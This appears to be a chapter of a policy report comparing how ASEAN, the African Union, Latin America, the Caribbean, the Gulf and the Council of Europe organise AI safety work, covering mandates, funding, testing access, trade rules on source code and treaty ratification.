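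More regional bodies take on training than any other task. The network, the science committee, both cybersecurity centres and the proposed AI hub all plan to offer it or something close to it, and the banks have an online academy with 63 courses. Some variety is useful because a bank clerk and a cybersecurity analyst need different lessons. Testing frontier models has far less regional support and is not a main task for any body in the table. This may be because training is relatively cheap, pleases every member and rarely draws objections from developers.

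The yearly change of chair adds to the crowding. Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and made the safety network one of its 18 "Priority Economic Deliverables". The Philippines took over in 2026 with a different AI project, a deliverable on AI-powered growth for small businesses, which ASEAN (2026) welcomed in its May summit statement. The leaders also welcomed the proposed hub, as GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026) reports. Each chair has more reason to start something it can finish, or at least announce, within twelve months than to secure a budget for a body that its predecessor will get the credit for.

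The rules that companies have to obey are national. Vietnam passed a general law on AI in December 2025, while Singapore has relied more on voluntary frameworks and testing tools. A Singaporean bank that wanted to offer a loan chatbot in Vietnam would have to follow Vietnamese law and satisfy financial supervisors in both countries. It might also consult the ASEAN guide and the banks' baseline. If criminals tricked the chatbot into revealing customers' data, the cybersecurity agencies would respond and might inform the regional team. The AI Safety Network could study the case and warn other countries, but only if one of these offices told it what had happened.

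### The binding agreement next door

ASEAN can make binding rules for the digital economy when its members want them. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which the members signed in November 2026, is legally binding and covers the whole region. The Philippine trade official Allan Gepty said in SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026) that DEFA sets common rules for subjects including cross-border online commerce, electronic payments, consumer protection, data protection and cooperation on AI.

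On the pooling scale of Hooghe and colleagues, the network's voluntary declaration, which needs consensus but no ratification, scores 0.33 × 0.25 × 1, or about 0.08. If the DEFA binds only the states that ratify it, it scores 0.17, as ASEAN agreements usually do. This is twice the network's score but still far below that of a rule that a majority could impose on everyone.

Governments expect more immediate gains from trade than from safety. They hope the DEFA will help to double the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030. That forecast deserves some caution because estimates of the starting point differ. HeadTopics puts it at about $1 trillion, but Kao said in July 2026 that the digital economy had passed $300 billion in 2025, measured by the value of sales. Growing from $300 billion to $2 trillion in five years would require growth of about 46% a year, so those two figures probably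 measure different things. Even a much smaller gain would give trade ministers something to show to voters and exporters. They would find it harder to show that a successful safety test had prevented an accident.

The DEFA's AI section also looks weaker than the agreement's legal status suggests. Gepty said that agreements on AI among ASEAN members usually fall under economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers, and that members would negotiate the specific programmes after the DEFA takes effect. If nobody has defined what cooperation requires, a binding duty to cooperate can constrain a government little more than a non-binding one.

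Those later negotiations are an opportunity for the network. MyDIGITAL's press release says the network is aligned with the DEFA, specifically to encourage cooperation on safe and secure AI systems. When members write the agreement's AI programmes, they could assign some of them to the network. It would then have a task based on a treaty, and digital ministries could cite a legal commitment when they ask for money. The Barcelona Convention supports its non-binding action plan in much the same way. But trade officials lead on the DEFA and digital officials on the network, so somebody would have to bring them together before the programmes are settled.

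### Could trade rules get in the way of safety tests?

Digital trade agreements often limit when a government can demand a company's source code, the instructions that programmers write. These limits are meant to stop governments from forcing foreign companies to reveal trade secrets in return for market access. Four ASEAN members (Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam) have accepted such a rule in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement. The rule forbids them to require access to source code as a condition of selling mass-market software, but it does not cover software for critical infrastructure.

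A similar rule in the DEFA would not affect most current safety testing. An evaluator can learn a lot by questioning a model and studying its answers, which requires access to the model but not to its code. Developers can also share code voluntarily. But the rule could obstruct deeper tests, in which an evaluator may need to examine the code that filters dangerous requests or the model's weights, the numbers set during training that largely determine its behaviour. A rule that covers only source code might not cover weights, but a company could argue that it does and refuse access while lawyers settle the question.

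The exceptions therefore matter as much as the rule. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects source code and algorithms, but it lets a regulator demand them for a specific investigation or inspection. An exception like this would help a government after an accident, but it might not let the government examine every new frontier model before release, because a company could argue that routine testing is not a specific investigation. For AI safety, the best wording would also allow access for testing under confidentiality rules and state whether model weights count as source code.

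An ASEAN government acting alone is unlikely to demand the code of a leading American or Chinese model anyway, because the developer could refuse and withdraw the product. The risk is more serious in the longer term. If members later decided to make some tests compulsory, a trade rule they had accepted for other reasons could limit their options, and changing it would require them all to agree again.

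### What the network could realistically do

The network's best opportunity is to help members with work they already want to do but find wasteful to do separately. The simplest example is a common format for evaluation reports. If four countries each use their own format and want to read the other three countries' reports, officials have to make twelve conversions, and with all eleven members they would have to make 110. With a shared template, each country changes its format once, so the totals fall to four and eleven. Singapore's institute could supply a first draft of the template.

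Regional languages are another good subject. A model that refuses in English to explain how to commit a fraud might explain it in Khmer or Tagalog, and a developer in California may not have tested for this. Native speakers in each country can write realistic questions, which the network could collect in a shared set of tests. Developers would have a commercial reason to use the tests, since they want their products to work throughout the region. The network should keep some of the questions private, because a developer that had seen them all could train its model to pass.

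ASEAN has a promising precedent in nuclear safety. Its network of atomic energy regulators, ASEANTOM, has been working on a shared system for monitoring radiation, a platform for exchanging the data and a protocol for emergencies. ASEANTOM draws on standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the leaders' October 2025 statement. The AI network has a harder start because it has no comparable global standards to borrow, many members have no specialised AI regulator to send to its meetings, and the risk from a chatbot is much harder to measure than radiation.

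The network cannot make a developer provide a model for testing or a ministry disclose a failure. At the Manila summit, President Trump said the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" in AI and would stay ahead. As long as most frontier models come from outside the region, the network has to ask foreign companies and institutes for access. Eleven countries asking together would have more influence than one because they offer a larger market, but only if none of them offers the company easier terms in return for investment.

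Even if every member cooperates, money will limit what the network can do. Suppose its eleven members pay equal shares, as they do for ASEAN's general budget, and the least willing member will pay no more than $50,000 a year. The network would then have $550,000 a year. If each employee costs $100,000, including travel and office space, it could hire five people and have $50,000 left for everything else. Five people could maintain a template, run a language project and organise training. They could not run a serious programme of frontier testing, since a single set of tests in the testing game cost $6 million, nearly eleven years of the network's budget.

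Malaysia could pay more than an equal share, as hosts of the Mediterranean centres do, and it has shown that it wants the network to succeed. But it also has an AI industry to promote. At the August 2025 event where Kao spoke about the network, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched ILMU, a Malaysian AI model. This interest is a reason to let the other members help choose the director and see the accounts. It does not show that a Malaysian secretariat would be biased, and every capable host would have similar interests.

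The cybersecurity centre with Japan suggests that Japan and other partners could also fund the network. They would probably rather pay for courses and conferences, which have visible results, than for someone to maintain a database. AI companies could also contribute, but taking their money would make it awkward for the network to publish bad results about their models. It would be least risky to use outside money for equipment and translation, and have members pay the staff who decide what to test.

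### Is consensus a strength or a weakness?

Supporters of ASEAN's method can point to its speed, since only nine months passed between the ministers' endorsement of the network project and the leaders' declaration. A treaty with powers over developers would probably still be under negotiation, and some members might have refused to discuss it. The DEFA was substantially complete in October 2025, but members didn't sign it until November 2026, and its AI programmes have yet to begin.

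Voluntary membership also suits a group with very different resources. Timor-Leste was still working through the requirements of ASEAN membership when it joined in October 2025. It could send an official to a course on AI fraud but could hardly run its own evaluation institute. If the network had come with expensive duties, the countries that most need help would have had the strongest reason to stay out. Members also have different foreign loyalties. Some are drawn to the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization and others to the American-led Pax Silica initiative, so they may find it easier to share test questions than to agree on whose rules to follow.

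Consensus has not prevented ASEAN from completing most of what it planned in other fields. In May 2026 its leaders welcomed a completion rate of 87.4% for the activities in their economic plan for the decade to 2025, which is better than ASEAN's reputation for neglecting its plans would suggest. However, ASEAN did the counting, and its members chose the activities. A workshop counts as complete even if nobody used what they learned. In the same statement, the leaders called for stronger "implementation and follow-through", so they did not think they had solved the problem of carrying out their plans.

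Critics of the argument about speed rightly point out that the declaration was quick because it postponed questions of money and operations, and that the timetable then slipped on those questions. Consensus also lets the most reluctant member decide how much everyone does. If ten governments want the network to publish a worrying test result and one fears it will scare off an investor, the ten may have to keep quiet or publish separately.

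Requiring consensus does more harm when members want different things. With the haze, one member was the main source of the smoke and could block action against itself. Nearly all members buy their frontier AI models from companies elsewhere, so their interests are closer and a veto should do less damage. But they still compete for data centres and AI investment, and a government that has just attracted a large developer may not want its neighbours to criticise that developer's model. Consensus is likely to work fairly well for shared tests of fraud and language, but badly for any decision that would make a member lose an investment.

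The members do not all have to move at the same pace. ASEAN's Charter lets some members carry out economic commitments before the others if all agree, and a voluntary network has even more freedom. Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam could begin with a shared set of tests and let the others join when they have the staff. Singapore is well placed to propose this because it took over as chair for 2027 and already has an institute that can do the technical work. It would have to use its year as chair to pay for Malaysia's project instead of launching its own, as chairs are usually tempted to do.

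## How do Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Gulf coordinate on AI safety?

Governments in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Gulf mostly treat AI safety as one part of wider programmes on growth, skills and ethics. Southeast Asia is unusual in planning a regional network specifically for AI safety. Africa has the longest list of regional safety tasks, but most are still plans.

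### The African Union's strategy

Africa's main regional text is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which its member states' foreign ministers adopted in Accra in July 2024. The idea of a common position goes back at least to 2019, when a working group was proposed to study one, according to the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument.

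The African Union's founding treaty lets the ministers decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus, so a single government has less power to block a decision than it would in ASEAN. This difference matters little when the decision is only advice.

The strategy covers 2025 to 2030. After preparations in 2024, it has three steps:

- **2025–2026:** set up governance bodies, write national strategies, raise money and train staff
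- **2027:** review progress and refine the indicators
- **From 2028:** carry out the core projects

This order makes sense for a continent where only six countries had a separate national AI strategy when the ministers met. By July 2025, Okolo and Raji counted 13 countries with a strategy or a draft policy. But the core projects will begin more than three years after adoption, and AI systems can change a lot in that time.

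The strategy defines a safe and secure system narrowly, as one that keeps out unauthorised users, avoids data breaches and contains any breach that occurs. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong drug dose could meet this definition. The accompanying list of threats, which draws on a British government paper, is much broader and includes fraud, child abuse images, synthetic media that erode trust in elections, and failures in critical infrastructure and military systems.

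The most relevant planned measures are:

- an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security
- a centre of excellence to analyse risks to digital networks, political institutions and critical infrastructure
- an annual conference on AI safety and security
- technical standards for safe AI systems
- public registers of the AI systems in use, with any incidents and instructions for complaints
- an independent ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build large new systems with significant effects on African societies

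The ethics board would come closest to controlling what developers build. A university in Nairobi might apply to it, but a company in California would not have to. The registers look more practical because governments can start with the systems their own ministries buy.

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, welcome the strategy but criticise its limited attention to technical measures, such as tools to detect misinformation. They add that the strategy's success depends on whether member states turn its principles into policies and enforceable rules.

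### Who carries it out, and who pays?

Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for the strategy and are supposed to carry it out through national strategies. The African Union Commission, the organisation's permanent staff in Addis Ababa, coordinates their work and leads Africa's participation in global negotiations. It must also write a five-year implementation plan.

Much of the practical help comes from AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency. It and other specialised African Union institutions give governments technical assistance with AI policy, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*. The same page reports that 22 of the 35 countries interested in help with the African Union's data policy framework were receiving it. The other 13 were still waiting, so a lack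 of staff and money seems to limit this work more than governments' reluctance does.

The agency, AUDA-NEPAD, also has its own plan for 2025 to 2030, the *AI Roadmap for Africa*. It could complement the Commission's continental plan for the same years if the agency turns the Commission's aims into projects. But having two plans could also leave a small ministry unsure which requests to answer first.

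The section on raising money in the African Union's AI strategy does not give an amount. It says the Union and its members should invest and seek funds from partners. Other sections propose a financing strategy, a regional fund for responsible AI and two forums on financing. Foreign partners already pay for much of the Union's programme work. In 2016 its leaders agreed on a 0.2% levy on eligible imports to make the Union more independent, but many members have not applied the levy. Donors will therefore have a large say in which parts of the strategy go ahead, as they do in the Mediterranean.

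Monitoring is also still mainly at the planning stage. It would consist of an African AI readiness index, a public dashboard and the 2027 review. All three need data from member states, which face no penalty if they send none.

The Commission has been more active in diplomacy. On 7 September 2026 it convened African ambassadors in Geneva to coordinate their position on digital technology and AI, and signed an agreement with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, according to iAfrica's *Africa's AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*. A common position costs little compared with a testing laboratory, and Africa's 54 votes can matter in a United Nations negotiation. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, treats the strategy as an example of how African governments can agree on priorities before such talks reach their final stages,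 but notes that control over infrastructure and agendas remains concentrated elsewhere.

The iAfrica article, an opinion piece by a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, recommends that governments and companies record what each AI agent (a system that can take actions on its own) may read, change, spend or send. African governments could do this because they can decide what permissions an agent gets in their own tax offices, even though they cannot easily control how an American developer trains a model.

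### The regional economic communities

The African Union recognises eight regional economic communities, which began mainly as trade blocs. Officials from five of them contributed to the AI strategy: those for West, Central, East and Southern Africa, and COMESA, whose members stretch from Egypt to Eswatini. Under the strategy, the communities would take part in a planned coordination mechanism, encourage investment and help hold regional forums.

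These tasks are modest for bodies that can sometimes do more than the African Union. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted a binding act on data protection in 2010, four years before the African Union had a convention on the subject. As Hooghe and colleagues found, ECOWAS also has an unusually independent secretariat and a court that hears cases from private individuals. A West African rule on AI could therefore be better enforced than a continental one.

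Relying on these communities has two drawbacks. Many countries belong to several of them (Kenya is in both the East African Community and COMESA), so separate AI rules could conflict. States can also leave. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS, the West African community, in January 2025 after a political dispute, and its AI rules would no longer apply to them.

### Smart Africa's Africa AI Council

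Africa also has a continental body outside the African Union, Smart Africa, an alliance of governments, companies and development partners that promotes digital technology. The alliance, based in Kigali, grew out of a manifesto that several African leaders adopted in 2013. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs its board, which includes 42 heads of state, an African Union commissioner and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

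The Africa AI Council has 15 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to Techpoint Africa's *Smart Africa launches Africa AI Council to drive the continent's AI ambitions*. Its role is advisory, and it cannot bind governments. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* lists five fields of work: computing infrastructure, data infrastructure, skills, market uses and governance. Safety is not a separate field, though it could come under governance.

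The Council took about a year to go from endorsement to a meeting in person:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali endorses the Council |
| November 2025 | Smart Africa's board formally establishes it |
| January 2026 | It holds its inaugural meeting |
| March 2026 | News reports cover its first meeting in person, in Barcelona |

MEA Tech Watch's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026) reports that Algeria's telecommunications minister joined the Council's January meeting. Ministers are useful members because they can take the Council's advice back to their own governments. The Barcelona meeting took place alongside a large mobile-industry trade fair. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026) reports that a Smart Africa director described progress on coordinated policy,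 training and partnerships, but it mentions no specific decision, budget or project. The Council does meet, but Gray's research on "zombie" organisations suggests that meeting is weak evidence of effect.

Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* proposes giving the Council a more definite safety role. The Council would convene a temporary working group to advise on safety and security, and would set up a permanent regional task force. This would cost less than founding a new organisation, and the Council's links to heads of state might help the task force get answers from ministries. But the companies on Smart Africa's board could be a problem if the task force wanted to criticise products they sell.

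A private initiative has set up another council, APiAC. Its six members come from fields including journalism, language technology and finance, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*. The council will meet quarterly for an initial two years, commission research and publish advice on whether AI serves the public. It has no regulatory power, but its members do not represent governments, so they can criticise governments more freely than ministers on the Africa AI Council can.

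### Why the Malabo Convention took nine years

A binding African treaty on AI would probably take a long time, judging by the African Union's Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, which took almost nine years to come into force. Leaders adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014, and it took effect on 8 June 2023. It needed ratification by 15 member states, of which there are now 55, and Mauritania became the fifteenth in May 2023. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, which have some of the continent's largest digital economies, were not among the 15.

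The Convention already applies to some uses of AI, because it restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing of personal data. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans without human involvement could breach this rule in a country that has ratified the Convention and put it into national law.

Segun and colleagues report that 36 African countries have data-protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, so a general unwillingness to legislate does not explain the delay. At least 21 of the countries with data-protection laws were not among the 15 whose ratifications brought the Convention into force.

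The Convention was probably harder to ratify because it combines electronic commerce, data protection and cybercrime, so several ministries in each government had to agree. A ministry of justice that objected to the cybercrime section could hold up the data protection section. The Mediterranean countries avoided this problem by putting separate subjects in separate protocols.

The Convention also requires each country to have an independent data-protection authority and a national cybersecurity policy, but it came with no fund to help pay for them. Governments could also get much of the benefit elsewhere. West African states had their own regional community's rules on data, and several African countries joined the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which offered cooperation with police in Europe and the United States. The African treaty offered less because the larger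 African economies had not joined. A government that faced all of these conditions had little reason to ratify quickly, though it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

If the African Union adopted an AI treaty in 2028 and ratification again took nine years, the treaty would take effect in 2037. A short framework convention that needed few ratifications and had separate protocols might be faster. For rules on current AI systems, national laws and the regional economic communities look more promising.

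### The proposal for an African AI safety institute

Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers and practitioners, proposed an African AI safety institute in 2025. At the time, the continent had no centre dedicated to AI safety research and policy. Kenya was the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes, and it took part through a special envoy.

The proposed institute would:

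- test AI models developed in Africa
- obtain access to powerful computers so that it could evaluate frontier models
- study the region's risks, and develop tools to detect and reduce them
- set up local teams for particular problems, such as manipulation of public opinion
- help governments and regulators build their own expertise
- represent African priorities in international discussions

The main argument for it is that few countries have anything similar. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed showed any activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. Only Kenya had evidence of government frameworks, government actions and work by others, the three types the index looked for. But the data cover November 2021 to November 2023, before the continental strategy and several national ones, so the current share may well be higher.

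Another argument is that tests designed elsewhere miss African problems. Segun and colleagues cite Meta's failure to flag some hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war. They propose an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages. According to research that Capital FM cites, major AI models support only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, and only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy receive consistent coverage. Writing and checking tests in African languages requires native speakers, and an African institute could find them more easily than a British one.

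Testing frontier models would be harder. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes complex automated evaluations difficult, according to Segun and colleagues. An institute could rent computers abroad, but like the ASEAN network, it would need developers' permission for deeper tests.

Segun and colleagues propose that the institute work with a network of African scholars and practitioners, but they do not specify its legal form, governing body or budget. They note that some existing institutes are inside government departments and others are independent.

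This choice matters a great deal for the early warning system, which would detect coordinated political messages across social media, messaging services and radio. It could stop incitement to violence, but a government could also use it to find its critics. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and note that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. An institute under an independent board, with published rules on what data it may collect, would be much safer than one that reported to security ministries. Independence would make it harder to get information from those ministries, but the added safety seems worth it.

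The same group also proposes an annual forum on AI safety under the African Union Commission, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all members. The proposal builds on the annual conference in the continental strategy. Joint negotiation may be the forum's most valuable function, since most African countries are too small a market to get much from a developer by negotiating alone.

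By late 2026, Africa's safety plans and institutions had reached these stages:

| Body or project | Origin | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance | African Union | Members appointed by 2025 |
| Africa AI Council | Smart Africa | Has met since January 2026 |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety | Continental strategy | Planned for 2025–2026 |
| Safety task force | Brookings | Proposed |
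| African AI safety institute | Segun and colleagues | Proposed |
| Annual safety forum | Continental strategy, expanded by Segun and colleagues | Proposed |
| Review of the strategy | Continental strategy | Due in 2027 |

The centre, the task force and the institute would overlap heavily and need the same scarce experts, and donors are unlikely to pay for all three. The African Union could designate a university network as its centre of excellence and let it grow into the institute, while the Africa AI Council's task force took the network's findings to ministers.

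### Latin America's ministerial process

Latin American and Caribbean governments have coordinated mainly through meetings of ministers. At the first, in October 2023, they adopted the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI. Chile hosted the meeting with UNESCO and CAF, a development bank owned mostly by governments in the region. The declaration is a political statement, and the ministers used it to start work towards an intergovernmental council on AI.

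The ministers met again in Montevideo in October 2024 and adopted a second declaration and a roadmap. The roadmap is the process's action plan and covers subjects such as governance, skills and the protection of vulnerable groups. Neither text requires a government to pass a law or a company to test a model.

The ministers' Montevideo Declaration of 2024 is easy to confuse with an earlier one. In March 2023, researchers at Khipu, a Latin American AI conference, issued a Montevideo Declaration on AI and its impact on the region. Hundreds of people signed it as individuals, so it committed no government, and only the 2024 text can be cited as a regional commitment. Because the 2023 signatories did not need every government's approval, they could criticize the companies and countries that dominate AI more freely than ministers could.

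The process has no treaty and no large secretariat of its own, so it relies on three established organisations:

- **UNESCO** supplies the common standards. Its members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, and World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes two tools that go with it, one for assessing a country's readiness and one for assessing a system's ethical impact.
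- **CAF** helps to organise the meetings and can finance projects. It can also lend to governments that want to build digital services, and could make a safety assessment a condition of a loan.
- **ECLAC**, the United Nations economic commission for the region, supplies data and runs a separate process for digital ministers, known as eLAC. With CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, it publishes an index that compares countries' AI infrastructure, research and governance.

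This is a fairly clear case of orchestration, since the organisations have money, data and methods that the ministers' process lacks. A government can use UNESCO's assessment to find gaps in its laws and CAF's money to fill them. The index provides the comparable figures that peer review needs, although it measures how ready countries are to use AI more than how safe their systems are.

The arrangement depends on organisations with other priorities. UNESCO also stands to lose income, because the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026. The AI ministers' meetings overlap with eLAC, so a small digital ministry may have to prepare for both. The two processes could share focal points and a reporting form, which would reduce ministries' work without closing either one.

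Binding rules come from individual countries. In July 2023, before the Santiago meeting, Peru, for example, passed a law to promote and regulate AI. The ministers' roadmap could help such laws develop in compatible ways, but it gives no regional office the power to check them.

### The Caribbean

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has 15 full members, most of them small island states, and a secretariat in Guyana. Its treaty provides for cooperation in many fields, so its governments could take up AI without founding another organisation. But the best-known regional text on AI policy is UNESCO's Caribbean AI policy roadmap, published in 2021 after consultations in the region. The roadmap is advisory and gives CARICOM no power to make a member act.

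Small countries have a particularly strong case for sharing the work. An island with 100,000 people cannot justify a team to evaluate chatbots, but its hospitals and banks may use the same products as its neighbours' do. If 15 governments each paid $40,000 a year, they could employ a shared team of perhaps five or six people to test how a few widely used products handle local dialects, laws and medical advice, and to write standard clauses for government contracts.

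Caribbean governments can also take part in the Latin American ministerial process and in ECLAC, which gives them access to more expertise. But island states may get little time in meetings dominated by Brazil, Mexico and other large countries. CARICOM would be most useful if it agreed on a common position before these meetings, as African ambassadors did in Geneva.

### The Gulf: rich states, little regional authority

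The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) consists of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Its 1981 charter requires unanimity on substantive matters. Members contribute equally to the budget of its secretariat in Riyadh. The GCC had exactly as little authority as ASEAN on Hooghe and Marks's scales. Its joint work on AI appears to consist of advice on ethical use, with no binding duties for governments or developers.

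In the Gulf, national programmes are far ahead of regional ones. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi has developed the Falcon family of AI models. Saudi Arabia created a national authority for data and AI in 2019. It has also issued AI Ethics Principles that emphasise safe and reliable systems, as the World Internet Conference notes.

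Several Gulf governments could easily afford the tests in the testing game by themselves, so a lack of money does not explain the weak regional role. These governments compete to attract data centres, foreign developers and skilled researchers, which gives them less reason to hand the testing to a common body. A government that wants to be the region's AI hub may be reluctant to let a rival's officials examine its main projects.

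Gulf companies also have influence beyond the GCC. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024. Segun and colleagues see a risk that such investments will make African countries dependent on foreign technology. Kenya would need to protect itself through the contract or its own laws, since the GCC has no authority over what a member state's companies do there.

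The GCC could still develop a common set of Arabic safety tests. Its six members share a written language, and their governments want chatbots that understand local dialects. Common tests would help all six without revealing much about any one country's plans.

### Comparing the regions

| | Africa | Latin America | Caribbean | Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | Non-binding AI strategy, binding convention on data and cybersecurity | Ministers' declarations and a roadmap | CARICOM treaty for general cooperation, UNESCO's advisory AI roadmap | GCC charter for general cooperation, advice on AI ethics |
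| **Secretariat** | African Union Commission, with Smart Africa's for the AI Council | Support from UNESCO, CAF and host governments | CARICOM's in Guyana | GCC's in Riyadh |
| **Money** | Members and donors, with no sum set for the strategy | Hosts, UNESCO and CAF | Small national budgets and donors | Equal shares for the secretariat, large national AI budgets |
| **Monitoring** | Index and dashboard planned, review due in 2027 | Index from ECLAC and CENIA, UNESCO assessments | UNESCO assessments, partial coverage in the index | Mainly national |
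| **Explicit safety tasks** | Expert group, centre of excellence, conference, standards, registers | Mainly ethical use and protection of vulnerable groups | Mainly ethical use | Mainly ethical use, with safety in national principles |

Of the four regions, Africa has set out the most detailed AI safety tasks but has not secured the money to carry them out. The Gulf states have the money but do most of the work nationally. Latin America has the best regional monitoring because established organisations were already collecting data when the ministers began to meet.

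None of these arrangements lets a regional office require a developer to submit a model for testing. Africa's binding convention comes closest to constraining the use of AI, but it regulates personal data and leaves enforcement to national authorities. A ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe must therefore test it, pay someone else to test it or rely on the developer's claims.

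## What do the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI bodies show?

Europe has tried both a weak and a strong mandate on AI. The Council of Europe has written a framework convention that relies on governments to carry it out. The European Union has a binding law and officials who can fine developers.

### Two organisations with similar names

The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and is based in Strasbourg. Its 46 member countries include all 27 EU members (Brown, 2024, *New Council of Europe framework convention on Artificial Intelligence and human rights*). It exists to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It can't pass laws, so it drafts treaties, which bind only those that ratify them. Its best-known institution is the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against member states.

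The EU is a separate organisation from the Council of Europe, with its own budget, legislature and Court of Justice. Two EU institutions, the European Council and the Council of the EU, have similar names but are not part of the Council of Europe.

The EU and the Council of Europe finished their AI texts almost simultaneously in the summer of 2024, according to *Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025). The EU's AI Act regulates products and models on the EU market. The Council of Europe's text is a framework convention meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

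### What the Convention asks of governments

The Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to withdrawal. Parties must follow principles such as equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability. The text usually says that a party "shall adopt or maintain measures", so a government whose laws already protect these principles may not have to change anything. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, by lawyers at Doughty Street Chambers, describes much of the language as encouragement and promotion rather than precise legal rights.

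Article 16, on risk, is more detailed. It requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must consider how severe and probable the harm is, continue throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and written records. "Where appropriate", they must also require tests before a system's first use and after any significant change. Each government must consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium, but the decision is left to that government.

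Suppose a city wants to use a model to pick out welfare claims for fraud checks. Under these rules, somebody would have to ask whether the model flags immigrants more often than others, test it before launch and keep a record of the results. People whose benefits stopped would need an authority to complain to and enough information to contest the decision.

The convention leaves oversight to each country. Under Article 26, each party must name at least one body to check compliance, and the body must be independent and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A country with several such bodies must help them cooperate "where practicable", which is a sensible response to overlapping mandates. But nobody at the Council of Europe can decide whether a national body has enough resources.

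### Companies, security and research

The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts", but can choose whether to apply the Convention's principles and duties directly to companies or take "other appropriate measures".

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three signatories that have so far declared how they will cover private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and duties to them, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures but has not specified them. A firm that runs a benefits chatbot for a ministry would have the same duties in Norway and Ukraine, but if it sold the chatbot to a private bank, its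 duties in Ukraine would depend on the measures the government took.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes this as an "opt-in" for companies. That is a fair description of the full duties, but it slightly understates the clause, because a party that took no action at all on private companies would be in breach. However, the text sets no minimum for what counts as appropriate.

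The Convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities should still respect international law and democratic institutions. Hoxtell, who interviewed seven people involved in or familiar with the process, found that the United States had wanted to include national security. American officials thought this would keep out governments, such as China's, that would not accept limits on their security services. The EU's members had not given the European Commission a mandate to agree, because they had just insisted on a similar exception in the AI Act.

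The research exception matters most for frontier models. The Convention does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its main duties would therefore usually not cover a developer who discovers that an unreleased model can help people break into computer networks. Governments must still exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about serious risks, including those that arise in research, but they can only pass on what developers have told them.

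### One ratification in two years

The Convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, and at least three of the five must be member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to Overheid.nl:

| Group | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 15 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |
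| Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay | 5 | 0 |

European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Since the EU signed on behalf of its 27 members and none of them has signed separately, those three will probably have to come from the other 15 European signatories, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and several very small states.

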